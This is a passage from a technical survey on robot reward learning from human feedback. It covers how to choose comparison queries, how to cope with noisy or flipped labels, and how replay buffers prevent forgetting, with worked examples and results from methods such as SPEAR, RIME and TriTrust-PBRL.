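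The 4.9 or 5.1 question comes from volume removal, a selection score that was popular at the time. It favours questions expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question showing the person two identical clips gets the best possible score. Each answer then has a probability of one half under every candidate, and the formula wrongly counts this as ruling out as many candidates as possible. The method had worked in practice only because the search usually got stuck on other questions before finding this one.

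Choosing comparisons by mutual information avoids the mistake. For each comparison, mutual information equals the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer minus the person's own uncertainty when answering. Two identical clips score zero, since the person would be as uncertain as the robot. In user tests, people found the resulting questions easier. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) also reports fewer wrong answers than with volume removal, especially early on, and faster learning.

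However, mutual information accounts only for difficulties that the prediction model includes. The Bradley-Terry model treats a choice as hard when two clips have similar reward totals. It has no term for a gripper hidden from the camera, or for a one-second clip that is too short to follow. Christiano and colleagues suspected that confusing short clips were why their program failed to get past the first level of the game Qbert with human feedback.

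A program can account for the chance that a person can't answer by multiplying the information in a clear answer by the probability of getting one. Suppose a clear answer provides 0.7 bits for pair A and 0.4 bits for pair B, but the person can answer 40% of the time for A and 90% of the time for B. The expected information is 0.28 bits for A and 0.36 bits for B, so the program would show pair B.

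| | Information in an answer | Chance of an answer | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.7 bits | 40% | 0.28 bits |
| Pair B | 0.4 bits | 90% | 0.36 bits |

Pair B is the better question, although a score that ignores the person would choose pair A.

This calculation assumes that a person who can't tell says so. Suppose a clear answer carries one bit and the person can give one 40% of the time. If they decline to answer the rest of the time, the expected information is 0.4 bits. If they guess at random instead, their answers are right 70% of the time but carry only 0.12 bits on average, because the program can't distinguish the guesses from the real answers. The interface should therefore include a "can't tell" button.

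### Showing clips that move differently

Ni and colleagues try to make comparisons easy by choosing clips with plenty of motion in different directions. They argue that selecting clips by uncertainty score sometimes produces ones in which the robot hardly moves, which are hard to judge and provide little information about the task.

Their program draws random pairs of clips and measures how tightly the positions of the robot's hand cluster in each clip. It keeps the 30% of pairs with the least clustering, since these show the most movement. It then finds the main direction of motion in each clip and selects the pairs whose two directions differ most.

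The directions come from principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the positions vary most. A line has no forward or backward, so the sign is arbitrary. With the score as printed, two identical movements could come out as opposite unless the code fixes the sign.

The complete system also rewards the robot for exploring unfamiliar places that resemble clips people preferred. Ni and colleagues added the system to PEBBLE and to MRN, a method that adjusts the reward model according to how well it helps the policy learn. They compared these two versions with five existing methods on six Meta-World tasks involving doors, windows and a handle. Each method could ask 250 questions on four of the tasks and 1,000 on the other two.

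| Method | Average success after training |
|---|---|
| SENIOR with MRN | 97% |
| SENIOR with PEBBLE | 86% |
| MRN with an exploration bonus (M-RUNE) | 70% |
| PEBBLE with an exploration bonus (RUNE) | 60% |
| MRN | 54% |
| PEBBLE | 53% |
| Questions from recent clips (QPA) | 53% |

On the door-lock task, SENIOR reached nearly 100% with 250 answers, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. The choice of clips and the exploration bonus each beat plain MRN on these tasks when used alone, so the choice of clips seems to help.

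But a program answered the comparisons by reading the simulator's true reward, and every pair is equally easy for the program. The experiments therefore can't show that people find these clips easier to compare. The improvement must have another cause, perhaps that clips with more movement contain more of the task.

Ni and colleagues also tested the trained policies on a real UR5 arm, with 20 attempts at each task. SENIOR opened a door in 85% of attempts, compared with 55% for the best competing method on that task. It opened a box in 90%, compared with 55%, and closed the box in 60%, compared with 35%. SENIOR and the best competing method both closed the door every time. The policies were trained entirely in simulation, so these results measure how well they transferred to the real arm and add no evidence about how to choose questions.

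### Predicting whether an answer will come

*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) selects comparisons using a score that includes the product of how informative and how answerable each one is. The teacher is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and may decline to answer. *SPEAR* compares single camera images instead of clips.

A small network predicts whether the teacher will answer. Its inputs describe how the two images differ, both overall and in local details such as whether the gripper is open. It trains on the teacher's earlier responses and keeps adapting as the robot reaches new situations. The program multiplies the network's prediction by the mutual information and selects a varied batch from the highest-scoring pairs.

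Wu and colleagues first tested five vision-language models on pairs of images from the same demonstration. When the images were similar, at most five frames apart, the models declined to answer 76% of the time, and only 62% of the answers they gave were correct. When the images were more than 30 frames apart, the models declined 28% of the time, and their answers were almost always correct.

SPEAR's final success rate averaged 88.9% on six Meta-World tasks. RL-VLM-F, which shows random pairs to the same vision-language model, averaged 65.1%. Text2Reward, in which a model writes the reward function as code, averaged 63.4%, and PEBBLE averaged 51.4% with answers based on the simulator's true reward. SPEAR also begins training with a rough reward function written by the vision-language model, so these averages don't isolate the effect of its questions.

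A more informative test, on opening a drawer, did not use the rough reward function. SPEAR needed 960 questions to reach a 30% success rate, and RL-VLM-F needed 1,640. The teacher declined 29.6% of SPEAR's questions and 55.5% of RL-VLM-F's, which left almost the same number of usable answers, 676 and 729. Nearly all of SPEAR's saving therefore came from asking fewer questions that the teacher couldn't answer.

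Wu and colleagues then compared four ways of choosing pairs on the same task, using a simulated teacher to save computation.

| Pairs chosen by | Success midway | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 1% | 14% |
| Information alone | 3% | 21% |
| Answerability alone | 22% | 70% |
| Information × answerability | 58% | 81% |

Whether the teacher can answer a comparison matters far more here than how informative the answer would be. The final success rates had standard deviations of 13 to 24 percentage points, so the difference between 70% and 81% is uncertain, although the combined score was also well ahead midway. The simulated teacher was built to decline more often when the true rewards of the two images were close. Vision-language models behaved the same way, but people may notice small differences that these models miss, and may guess when the models would decline to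 answer.

SPEAR also learned three tasks on a real Mobile ALOHA robot, using 720 comparisons to open a drawer, 660 to open a window and 500 to push a ball. No person answered the comparisons, but someone had to put the object back after every 50 steps, about 364 times for the drawer. Christiano and colleagues found that people took three to five seconds on average to answer a comparison, so a person could have answered all 720 for the drawer in an hour or less. Answering them may have been less work than resetting the drawer.

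### Asking about one feature of the reward

The person may also struggle because two clips differ in too many ways at once. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) focuses each comparison on the reward features that earlier teaching left unclear.

In this method, the reward is a weighted sum of features from a given list. For a robot carrying coffee, these might include its distance from a laptop, its distance from a bystander and how upright the cup is. The robot starts with a few demonstrations. If the demonstrator concentrated on the laptop, they may have shown clearly how far to stay from it while paying little attention to the bystander.

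An existing method sorts features into those the demonstrations covered well, those they left underspecified, and those irrelevant to the task. It keeps its weight estimates for the well-covered features, discards what it had inferred about the underspecified ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights close to zero. It then chooses questions by mutual information. Because nearly all the remaining uncertainty concerns the underspecified features, it tends to pick movements that differ in those.

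The program can also tell the person what to look at, for example the distance to the bystander. It then treats the answer as evidence about that feature alone.

In simulations with a seven-jointed arm, correcting the starting estimates improved the learned reward by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with ordinary selection by mutual information. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions. The explanations were less dependable. With one underspecified feature, they helped at first, but the learned reward got worse as more answers arrived. The person judged that feature in isolation, so the answers did not show how to balance it against the others.

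Twelve people then answered ten questions about rendered movements for each task and condition. Both the corrected estimates and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. Explanations also made the questions easier and reduced the perceived workload. But participants did not significantly prefer the explanations, and some disliked having to focus on a single feature.

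The answers came from real people, so the study is stronger evidence about ease than the SENIOR or SPEAR experiments. But Merker and colleagues gave the program the correct list of underspecified features in every condition, so the study doesn't show what happens when the robot misjudges what it was taught. In the simulations, mistaking a well-covered feature for an underspecified one made the initial reward worse until enough answers had arrived. The method also needs a list of features in advance, which a neural reward model trained on camera images does not have.

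### The price of an answer

Counting questions can be misleading because some take much longer to answer than others. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead choose questions by how many bits of information the answers provide per second. They measured how long people took to judge whether words were positive or negative, and used simulated annotators based on human data to estimate how many questions a classifier would need to reach 75% accuracy.

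| Task for the person | Seconds per question | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 min |
| Pick and label one word out of four | 6.5 | 468 | 51 min |
| Rank four words and mark the last positive one | 17.3 | 191 | 55 min |

Ranking needs by far the fewest questions but takes slightly longer overall than picking one word. Watching four clips of a robot would take a person more time than reading four words, so the best format for robots could well be different.

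Clip length also matters. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. With very short clips, people spent much of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and they chose the shortest clips for which this was true.

Bıyık and colleagues' program subtracts the cost of each question from its expected information and stops asking when the result is not positive for any remaining question. If a designer sets the cost of a comparison at 0.3 bits, the robot will ask about pair B from the earlier example, which has an expected information of 0.36 bits, but not about pair A, which has 0.28.

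## Learning when some answers are wrong

A program can choose its questions well and still receive wrong answers. The right way to handle them depends on their cause, because a method that removes occasional errors can make consistent ones worse.

### Where errors come from

The simplest errors are random flips, where every answer has the same chance of being wrong, for example because a person presses the wrong button or glances away. Most experiments simulate this by reversing correct answers with a fixed probability. Random flips tend to cancel out as answers accumulate.

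Errors can also concentrate on hard cases. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) study comparisons of language-model responses and treat mistakes as dependent on what the person is judging. Their method estimates a separate flip probability for each comparison from the length of the responses, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart the model scores them. An average noise rate hides such differences. If a person is wrong about 5% of moves in open space and 40% of moves near an obstacle, a robot arm that asks mostly near the obstacle will get wrong answers close to 40% of the time.

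Some teachers are consistently wrong because they have swapped the two buttons or misunderstood the task. More answers from them only increase the program's confidence in the wrong conclusion. Yet a teacher who always gives the opposite answer is as informative as one who is always right, provided the program can tell them apart.

Finally, the device that reads the answer can fail even if the person judged correctly. Wang and colleagues' EEG classifier misread between 27% and 45% of judgements. Designers can estimate how common device errors are from the calibration session, but they rarely have such an estimate for a person's own mistakes.

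### How often people are wrong

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) cites earlier estimates that 5% to 38% of preference labels are wrong and that labellers disagree about 25% of the time. If two labellers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e) for an error rate e. A disagreement rate of 25% then means that each is wrong about 15% of the time. Even that may be too much for an ordinary learner. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites the *B-Pref* benchmark's finding that performance can fall sharply when 10% of labels are wrong.

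Human preference labels look far less reliable in two datasets where people compared clips of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked the labels against the task's reward and found that 60% contradicted it in one dataset and 55% in the other. They call these contradictions noise and consider them the main limit on their method's results on these datasets.

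Carelessness alone can't explain a rate of 60%, because someone who guessed every answer would be wrong only half the time. Chance could account for part of the excess. Rajaram and colleagues report using preference datasets of 100 to 500 pairs, including hand-manipulation data from the same source. With 100 pairs, guessing would typically give an error rate within five percentage points of 50%, so 60% would be somewhat unusual. With 500 pairs, 60% would be very unlikely.

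The people may instead have been judging something other than the reward, such as how steadily the hand held the pen. Their answers would then be correct labels for a different goal, and filtering them out would remove evidence of what the people wanted. A learner that trusted mostly reversed labels should do badly, but the policies that Yang and colleagues trained on these labels scored 70 and 89 by the task's own measure, while the weakest method they tested scored 4.5 and 14.

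The good scores don't prove that the labels were informative. These policies learned from recorded behaviour, and such training can keep a policy close to competent recordings even if the reward is wrong. A better test would be to show the same people the same pairs again. Random errors would change between sessions, while people judging by a different goal would give the same answers.

### Keeping answers the model agrees with

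Wang and colleagues' purified buffer accepts an answer only if the trained network confidently agrees with it. To see why agreement helps, suppose that a label is right with probability p, the model's prediction is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. With only two possible answers, label and prediction agree either when both are right or when both are wrong. An agreed label is therefore right with probability

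pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.73, this is 0.438/0.546, or about 0.80, which happens to match the measured accuracy of the purified buffer with the less accurate teacher. If q = 0.5, the result is 0.6, so the filter doesn't improve accuracy. If q = 0.4, agreed labels are right only half the time, so the filter makes accuracy worse.

Despite this gain, at q = 0.73 the filter rejects 45% of all answers, including 27% of the correct ones. It accepts only answers that match the model's predictions, so the correct answers it rejects are the ones that contradict a wrong prediction, from which the model had the most to learn.

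Active querying makes this worse, because the robot asks where its model is unsure, and q is probably close to 0.5 there. Suppose q is 0.9 on the open stretch and 0.5 near the obstacle. With p = 0.6, the filter raises label accuracy to 93% on the open stretch but leaves it at 60% near the obstacle.

The formula also assumes independent errors, but a model trained on the labels it is checking violates this assumption. In the extreme case, a network memorizes every label, agrees with all of them and filters out nothing. A milder failure is more likely in practice. A teacher who is right 60% of the time and answers three questions about the same move has a 35% chance of giving at least two false answers. When that happens, the network learns the false answer, the filter accepts the false labels and rejects any true one, and further training makes the network more certain of the false answer.

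One remedy is to split the answers in half, train a model on each half, and use each model to check only the half it has not seen. The errors are then closer to independent, though each model has half as much training data. Both models can still make the same mistake if the teacher is consistently wrong.

A designer can estimate q from answers kept out of training. If the model agrees with a share a of them, then

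q = (a − 1 + p) / (2p − 1)

With p = 0.7 and a = 0.6, q is 0.75. But a typically varies by about five percentage points by chance when it is measured on 100 answers. That shifts q by 12 points for this teacher and 25 points for one who is right 60% of the time, so it is harder to check whether the filter is working when the teacher is noisier.

### Correcting the loss instead

A program can also keep every answer and adjust the training loss. Let e be the flip rate, L(y) the ordinary loss for the recorded answer and L(not y) the loss for the opposite one. The corrected loss is

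((1 − e) L(y) − e L(not y)) / (1 − 2e)

To check the correction, suppose the true answer is "good". The program records "good" with probability 1 − e and "bad" with probability e. If we average the corrected loss over both cases, the L(bad) terms cancel and the L(good) terms add up to ((1 − e)² − e²) L(good) / (1 − 2e), which equals L(good). On average, the network therefore trains as if every answer were correct.

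This holds only on average, and the formula is risky for a flexible network. At e = 0.3, it becomes 1.75 L(y) − 0.75 L(not y). As the network grows more certain of a recorded answer, L(not y) increases without limit, so the total keeps falling. Xu and colleagues show this effect in a version of the loss for language models. In ordinary training, the push towards a recorded answer fades as the model learns to predict it. The correction adds a constant e/(1 − 2e) to that push (0.75 at a flip rate of 30%), so training keeps driving the network to memorize the answer, even if it is false.

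Xu and colleagues instead include the probability e that an answer is flipped in the model's prediction. If the model gives the recorded answer a probability m, the loss is −log((1 − e)m + e(1 − m)). Christiano and colleagues allow for random answers in the same way. At e = 0.3, an answer with m = 0.12 produces a gradient of size 0.12 with respect to the logit of m, compared with 0.88 under the ordinary loss. This is a gentler form of filtering that discards no answers, but it most reduces the influence of those that contradict the model, so it can still preserve an early mistake.

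Noise removes information that no loss function can restore. If "good" counts as +1 and "bad" as −1, flipping each answer at random with probability e multiplies the expected average by 1 − 2e. The random spread of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so the program needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many answers to estimate the original average equally well.

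| Flip rate | Answers needed, compared with a perfect teacher |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

By this measure, Wang and colleagues' participant with a 45% noise rate would have to give about 20 times as many answers as the one with a 27% rate.

### Asking the same question again

Another option is to ask the same question three times and take the majority answer. With a teacher who is right 60% of the time, all three answers are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. Five answers raise this to 68%, and reaching 80% takes about 17 answers.

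Voting is usually a poor use of the query budget. By the factor above, one answer at 65% accuracy is worth about 2.2 answers at 60%, but it takes three to produce. The network would learn more from one question about each of three similar moves, as long as it can generalize from one to another. Votes make more sense for a few decisive states, where the program needs a reliable answer that does not depend on the model's own predictions.

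Majority voting also requires independent errors, because a person who has misunderstood the task will repeat the mistake each time. Even with independent errors, a vote is less accurate than a single answer when people are usually wrong. If a move is so misleading that people judge it correctly only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time.

### Filtering good-or-bad judgements

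Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, built a noise filter for evaluative feedback. It extends Deep COACH, a version of COACH that uses deep neural networks, and adds a classifier that predicts whether the teacher's correct answer for a state and action would be "good" or "bad". Training works as follows:

1. The classifier first learns from a small set of answers known to be correct.
2. The robot acts, and the teacher judges its actions at fixed intervals, for example every ten steps. Each answer goes into a buffer with its state and action.
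3. The program draws a random batch from the buffer and calculates the classifier's loss on each answer. A small loss means that the classifier considers the answer likely.
4. It keeps the answers with the smallest losses. At a noise rate of 30%, it keeps 70% of the batch.
5. It takes some of the answers with the largest losses and reverses them.
6. It trains both the policy and the classifier on the kept and reversed answers, then repeats the process.

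Suppose the batch contains ten answers and the noise rate is 30%. The program keeps the seven most plausible, might reverse the two least plausible, and leaves out the remaining one. The selection relies on the common observation that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorize individual errors.

Li and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks, with ten runs each: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and finding a key to open a door in a small grid. At 30% noise, their method beat Deep COACH on all three tasks and was the only method to pass the score that counts as success in the landing task. At 40% noise, it still did best on all three, but its learning was unstable on the pole task and it fell short of the success score in the landing task.

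A version of the method that discarded suspect answers instead of reversing them did worse in every task, and in the landing task it did worse than having no filter. Li and colleagues explain that the noise had also damaged the classifier, which then harmed the policy.

The classifier also has to keep learning. On the pole task with 30% noise, a fixed classifier became less accurate as the robot reached new states. When training continued, about 95% of the answers the classifier kept were eventually correct. At 40% noise, that share fell and then fluctuated because the classifier was learning from too many of its own errors.

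The number of correct answers needed at the start varied widely between tasks. On the pole task, 20 to 25 were enough to beat the baselines, and the best results took 35 to 40. The door task needed 12, and the landing task needed 150. When this first set itself contained errors, performance on the pole task was still good at 10% or 20% noise but began to suffer at 30%, because the filter has trouble correcting errors it learns at the start.

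These answers would also be harder to get from a person than their number suggests. Li and colleagues sampled states from across each task, used a trained expert policy to pick the best action in each, and labelled all other actions as bad. A person who could do this could also demonstrate the task. On a real arm, that person would have to judge states the robot has not yet reached, including those on the far side of the obstacle.

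The same expert policy acted as the teacher throughout and labelled any action that differed from its own choice as bad. The program was given the noise rate, which was constant over time and across questions. If a designer sets the rate to 30% when it is really 10%, the program sets aside three answers in ten, and at least two of those three are correct. Li and colleagues also assume that each state and action has a single correct judgement. This assumption fits TAMER but not the theory behind COACH. They plan a study with people.

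The filter matters mainly when answers are limited. Without it, Deep COACH still learned the pole task at 40% noise when answers were unlimited, though slowly. With a budget of 1,000 answers, it got worse over time.

### Filtering comparisons

RIME applies similar ideas to preference comparisons, but it doesn't need a known noise rate or a set of correct answers. It sets its threshold based on how well the reward model fits the answers that RIME currently treats as correct.

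If the largest loss on a trusted answer is ρ = 0.2, the model gives each trusted answer a probability of at least 0.82. Reversing one of these answers would lower its probability to at most 0.18 and raise its loss to at least 1.71. RIME can therefore treat any answer with a loss above roughly 1.71 as suspect. Cheng and colleagues approximate this threshold as −ln ρ + ρ/2. The difference between the two losses shrinks as the model's fit worsens. At ρ = 0.69, a trusted answer can have a probability of only 0.5, so reversing it would leave its loss unchanged, and the method can't separate true answers from false ones.

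Correct answers about a new kind of behaviour can also produce large losses. RIME therefore raises the threshold when losses vary widely, by an amount that shrinks during training. It trains on answers with losses below the threshold, reverses those with losses above a second, much higher threshold, and leaves out the rest.

Early filtering errors could still accumulate, so RIME gives the reward model a warm start. As in PEBBLE, the robot first explores without human feedback and earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. RIME trains the reward model to predict this exploration reward so that its initial scores aren't random. In two simulated walking tasks with 30% false answers, performance dropped less when human feedback began, and recovered faster, than without the warm start. But the warm start contains no information about what the person wants, so it can't replace a few reliable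 answers.

Cheng and colleagues report that RIME clearly outperforms earlier methods on six simulated robot tasks with noisy preferences. The teacher in these tests reversed correct answers at a fixed rate, so errors were no more likely on the close comparisons that people find hard.

### Several teachers of unequal reliability

If several people answer, the program can also learn whom to believe. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each teacher a trust value α and multiply the difference between two clips' rewards by it:

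P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(R₁ − R₂)))

If clip 1 scores 2 points higher than clip 2, a teacher with trust value α = 1 should choose clip 1 with probability 0.88, one with α = 0 with probability 0.5, and one with α = −1 with probability 0.12. TriTrust-PBRL learns the trust values and the reward model together. Reliable teachers get positive values, and careless ones get values near zero. A teacher who consistently gives the opposite answer gets a negative value, so the program can use their answers in reverse. The teachers don't have to judge the same pairs.

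Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves the predicted answers unchanged but makes the robot learn the opposite of the task, so the data can't show which signs are right. TriTrust-PBRL therefore starts with equal trust in every teacher and equal rewards for all clips, so that the majority of teachers sets the initial direction. In synthetic tests with ten teachers, it found the right direction in about 99% of runs when reliable teachers outnumbered reversed ones, but it was wrong in every run with one reliable teacher and three reversed ones. When it started from large random rewards, it found the right direction in only 36% of runs with three reliable teachers and one reversed.

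Hosseini and colleagues then trained simulated robots with three reliable teachers and one who consistently preferred the worse clip. On a task in which an arm sweeps an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL reached a success rate of about 85%, RIME reached roughly half that, and PEBBLE stayed near zero. The comparison puts RIME at a disadvantage because, as Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge, it was not designed for this kind of teacher. When a teacher who answered at random replaced the reversed one, all the methods learned and the differences were smaller.

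The teachers were all simulated, and few real teachers are likely to be wrong every time. When a simulated teacher reversed only some answers, its trust value ended near zero or slightly positive, so the program mostly ignored that teacher. Each teacher also has only one trust value, which can't describe someone who is reliable in the open but not near the obstacle. With a single teacher, there is no majority to compare answers against, so the program could only tell whether the teacher had mixed up the buttons by asking questions with known answers.

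### Treating the preferred clips as a group

Rajaram and colleagues' method, SARA (similarity as reward alignment), sorts clips into two groups instead of ranking individual pairs. One group contains all the clips that people preferred and the other contains the rest, with no record of which clips were compared with each other. Clips that people judged equal go into both groups.

One network turns each clip into a list of numbers, and a second combines many clips into a single summary. During training, the program repeatedly splits the preferred and non-preferred groups of clips at random. It adjusts the networks so that summaries of preferred clips resemble each other and differ from summaries of the other group. After training, the robot's reward at each moment is the similarity between its behaviour so far and the summary of all preferred clips. A mislabelled clip has little influence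 if it looks unlike most of its group.

The tests used six recorded datasets of simulated walking and kitchen tasks with existing preference labels, a share of which were reversed. Two of the competing methods use the Preference Transformer, a reward model trained on pairs. One uses it alone, and the other adds a filter that drops the answers with the largest losses. DPPO trains a policy without a reward model. These scores are averages across the six datasets, calculated from the published results.

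| Labels reversed | SARA | Preference Transformer | With filter | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78 | 77 | 75 | 70 |
| 10% | 78 | 77 | 74 | 68 |
| 20% | 78 | 67 | 71 | 55 |
| 40% | 71 | 61 | 64 | 52 |

SARA has almost no advantage with the original labels but a large one with 20% added errors. It still loses on some datasets, which the averages don't show. On one walking dataset with no added errors, SARA scored 80 and DPPO 108, and on one kitchen dataset with 40% added errors, SARA scored lowest of the four methods. The filter helped the Preference Transformer at the two higher noise rates but slightly hurt it at the lower ones, where most of the answers the filter removed were correct.

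So far, SARA works only with a fixed collection of recordings. It also loses information by splitting up the pairs. Early in training, both clips in a pair may show the arm crashing, and the less clumsy crash then counts as preferred behaviour. This is a serious drawback for a robot that asks questions as it learns.

### Choosing a method and checking what it discards

The first step is to estimate the noise rate by asking a few questions with known answers, preferably including some hard ones. If about 10% of the answers are wrong, collecting somewhat more data may be simpler than filtering. If the errors come from an EEG classifier with a measured error rate, the loss that builds the chance of a flipped label into its prediction is a sensible starting point because it discards no data. CANDERE-COACH suits good-or-bad judgements when someone can also provide reliable answers across the whole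 task. RIME suits comparisons when no such answers are available. TriTrust-PBRL needs several identifiable teachers, most of them reliable, and SARA needs a finished set of recordings. None of the four named methods has strong evidence from people answering a robot's questions during training.

Any filter that favours agreement can also discard answers that are correct but rare. By the time the arm first clears the obstacle, its model may have learned that nearly every move in that area is bad. If a person then approves of the successful moves, the approval contradicts the model, and the filter treats it as an error.

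One warning sign is that the filter rejects far more answers in one part of the task than the noise rate would explain. If 30% of answers are wrong overall but the filter rejects 70% of answers about moves above the obstacle, either the person is unusually unreliable there or the model is wrong. Rejected answers that agree with each other suggest that the model is wrong. If 30% of answers are flipped at random, the chance that eight or more of ten answers about the same move contradict a correct prediction is less than 0.2%. Another sign is that the filter accepts a growing share of answers while the robot's success on the hard part of the task does not improve.

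A designer can check whether the model was right to reject a person's answers by asking a sample of those questions again. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time and the program repeats 20 questions. About 14 of the new answers should agree with the model if it was right to reject the old ones, but only about 6 should if the person was right. This test fails if the person is consistently mistaken. The designer then has to ask a second person or measure an outcome, such as whether the arm reached the goal.

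The program should keep the original of every answer it rejects or reverses so that it can restore the answer later. This is especially important for reversed answers, because reversing a rare correct answer trains the robot to avoid the move that worked.

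## Storing data so that earlier learning is kept

A feedback buffer prevents forgetting only if the network keeps training on the old answers in it. How well this works depends on what the buffer holds and how often the program samples each part of it.

### How new answers erase old behaviour

Suppose a tiny model scores the move "straight ahead" with two weights. The score is w₁ on the open stretch and w₁ + w₂ near the obstacle, because w₂ counts only when the sensors detect something ahead. The arm makes the move if the score is positive. At first w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the score is positive everywhere and the arm hits the obstacle.

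The person then rejects the move near the obstacle several times, and the program trains on these answers with a target score of −1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Both weights affect the score near the obstacle equally, so both fall by 1, to w₁ = 0 and w₂ = −1. The score near the obstacle is now −1. But the score on the open stretch has also dropped, from 1 to 0, and the arm no longer moves forward there, although nobody objected to that.

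The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2 would fit both places. Training on the new answers alone doesn't find them, because the open stretch contributes nothing to the loss, and large networks forget in the same way. If each batch also contains old answers from the open stretch, a drop in w₁ raises the loss, and the next step pushes w₁ back up.

Active querying makes forgetting worse because the robot stops asking where it is already competent, so the newest answers don't cover the easy states and can't keep it from forgetting them. If the uncertainty estimate rises as the robot forgets, it asks about those states again and the person has to teach the same thing twice. If the estimate stays low, the robot starts to fail there without asking.

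*Accelerating Batch Active Learning Using Continual Learning Techniques* (2023) shows the effect outside robotics. The researchers trained a model on successive, actively chosen batches of examples. It did well on each new batch, but its accuracy on all the earlier ones dropped sharply. They remedied this with replay, mixing each new batch with a random sample of earlier examples. *Active Continual Learning* (2023) combined several query rules with several defences against forgetting, on image and text classification, and found that replay was consistently the best defence overall.

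### What to keep and what to discard

Replay can matter more than accurate feedback. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced D-COACH, in which the teacher signals how the robot should change its action. Despite its name, D-COACH does not build on the COACH algorithm described earlier. In tests with a simulated teacher, D-COACH learned more with a replay buffer and 20% wrong corrections than with perfect corrections and no buffer.

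But corrections of this kind go out of date. Suppose the arm moves 2 cm, the person signals "further", and the program stores 3 cm as the target, although 7 cm would be ideal. Once the policy has reached 6 cm, training on the stored target pulls it back towards 3 cm. According to *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025), D-COACH avoids this by keeping a small buffer of recent feedback, but this makes it overfit to recent attempts. A later version, BD-COACH, trains a second model to predict how the person would correct any given action, so it can estimate a new correction for the policy's current action.

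Other kinds of feedback stay valid for longer. A preference comparison concerns two recorded clips, so it stays valid however much the policy changes, unless the person's preferences shift. A demonstrated action also remains a usable example of what to do in that state. Old good-or-bad judgements remain valid under TAMER's assumptions but not under COACH's.

The program rarely needs to delete a person's answers to save space, since a thousand judgements about the arm's nine numbers fit in a small file. Camera recordings take more room, and a designer may also limit the buffer to save training time. The simplest rule for a full buffer is to discard the oldest item, but this is risky with active querying. If a buffer holds 200 items and the last 200 questions were all about the obstacle, it contains nothing about the approach.

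Reservoir sampling avoids this bias towards recent data. If the buffer holds 200 answers, the program stores the thousandth answer with probability 200/1,000, or 20%, in place of a randomly chosen one. Every answer so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer. The buffer still reflects what the robot chose to ask. If 80% of its questions concerned the obstacle, about 80% of the stored answers will too.

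Quotas also correct that. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, divide the buffer equally among the tasks the robot has learned. A buffer with room for 100 demonstrations holds 100 from the first task, then 50 from each of two tasks, then 33 from each of three. The program discards the excess at random. A robot with only one task could divide its buffer by region of the workspace instead, with a guaranteed number of slots for the approach.

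### Mixing old and new

Suppose the buffer holds 500 old answers and 50 new ones, and each training batch contains 100 answers. If the program samples uniformly, about 9 answers in each batch will be new. Every answer has the same influence, but the network is slow to learn from the new ones.

If the program takes half of each batch from either group, a new answer appears once per batch on average and an old one once in ten batches. More generally, for a new share f,

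repetitions of a new item / repetitions of an old item = (f / N_new) / ((1 − f) / N_old)

where N_new and N_old are the numbers of items in the two groups. With f = 0.5, the ratio is 500/50 = 10. With f = 0.2, it is 2.5.

Heavy repetition speeds up learning but also increases the effect of wrong answers. If 30% of the 50 new answers are wrong, half-and-half sampling trains the network on each of those 15 answers ten times as often as on any old one. A program that samples this way should therefore filter or discount suspect answers first. Wang and colleagues' purified buffer does the opposite, giving extra repetitions to answers that already match the network's predictions.

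### When stored rewards go out of date

A robot that learns from preference comparisons also has an experience buffer, which stores each step with the reward that the reward model assigned at the time. Each round of new answers changes the reward model, so the stored rewards go out of date. Suppose the buffer holds 900 steps in which the arm stops in front of the obstacle, each with a stored reward of 0.6. After more comparisons, the model assigns such steps only 0.1, and the buffer gains another 100 of them at this lower reward. The average across all 1,000 steps is still 0.55, so a network trained on them continues to assign a high value to a behaviour the person has rejected.

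*PEBBLE* (2021) recalculates the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes. This takes computation but no human time, and the robot learned much more from the same experience and feedback. Recalculating suits off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions taken by earlier policies. It would help much less with PPO, which Wang and colleagues used. Rewards from the environment, such as the arm's +10 for reaching the goal, never need recalculating.

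Relabelling can corrupt stored rewards if the reward model forgets. A model trained mostly on recent comparisons near the obstacle may start to score the approach incorrectly. The program would then copy these errors to every stored step of the approach, overwriting rewards that had been correct. The reward model therefore needs replay as much as the policy does. The program can also compare old and new rewards on a few familiar clips before overwriting anything.

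### Active collection and forgetting in one experiment

*RECALL* (Karli and Fitzgerald, 2026) tested both parts of the problem on π0-FAST, a large pretrained VLA that had already trained on the LIBERO collection of simulated manipulation tasks. The policy initially succeeded in 59.8% of attempts across ten of these tasks, with 50 attempts per task.

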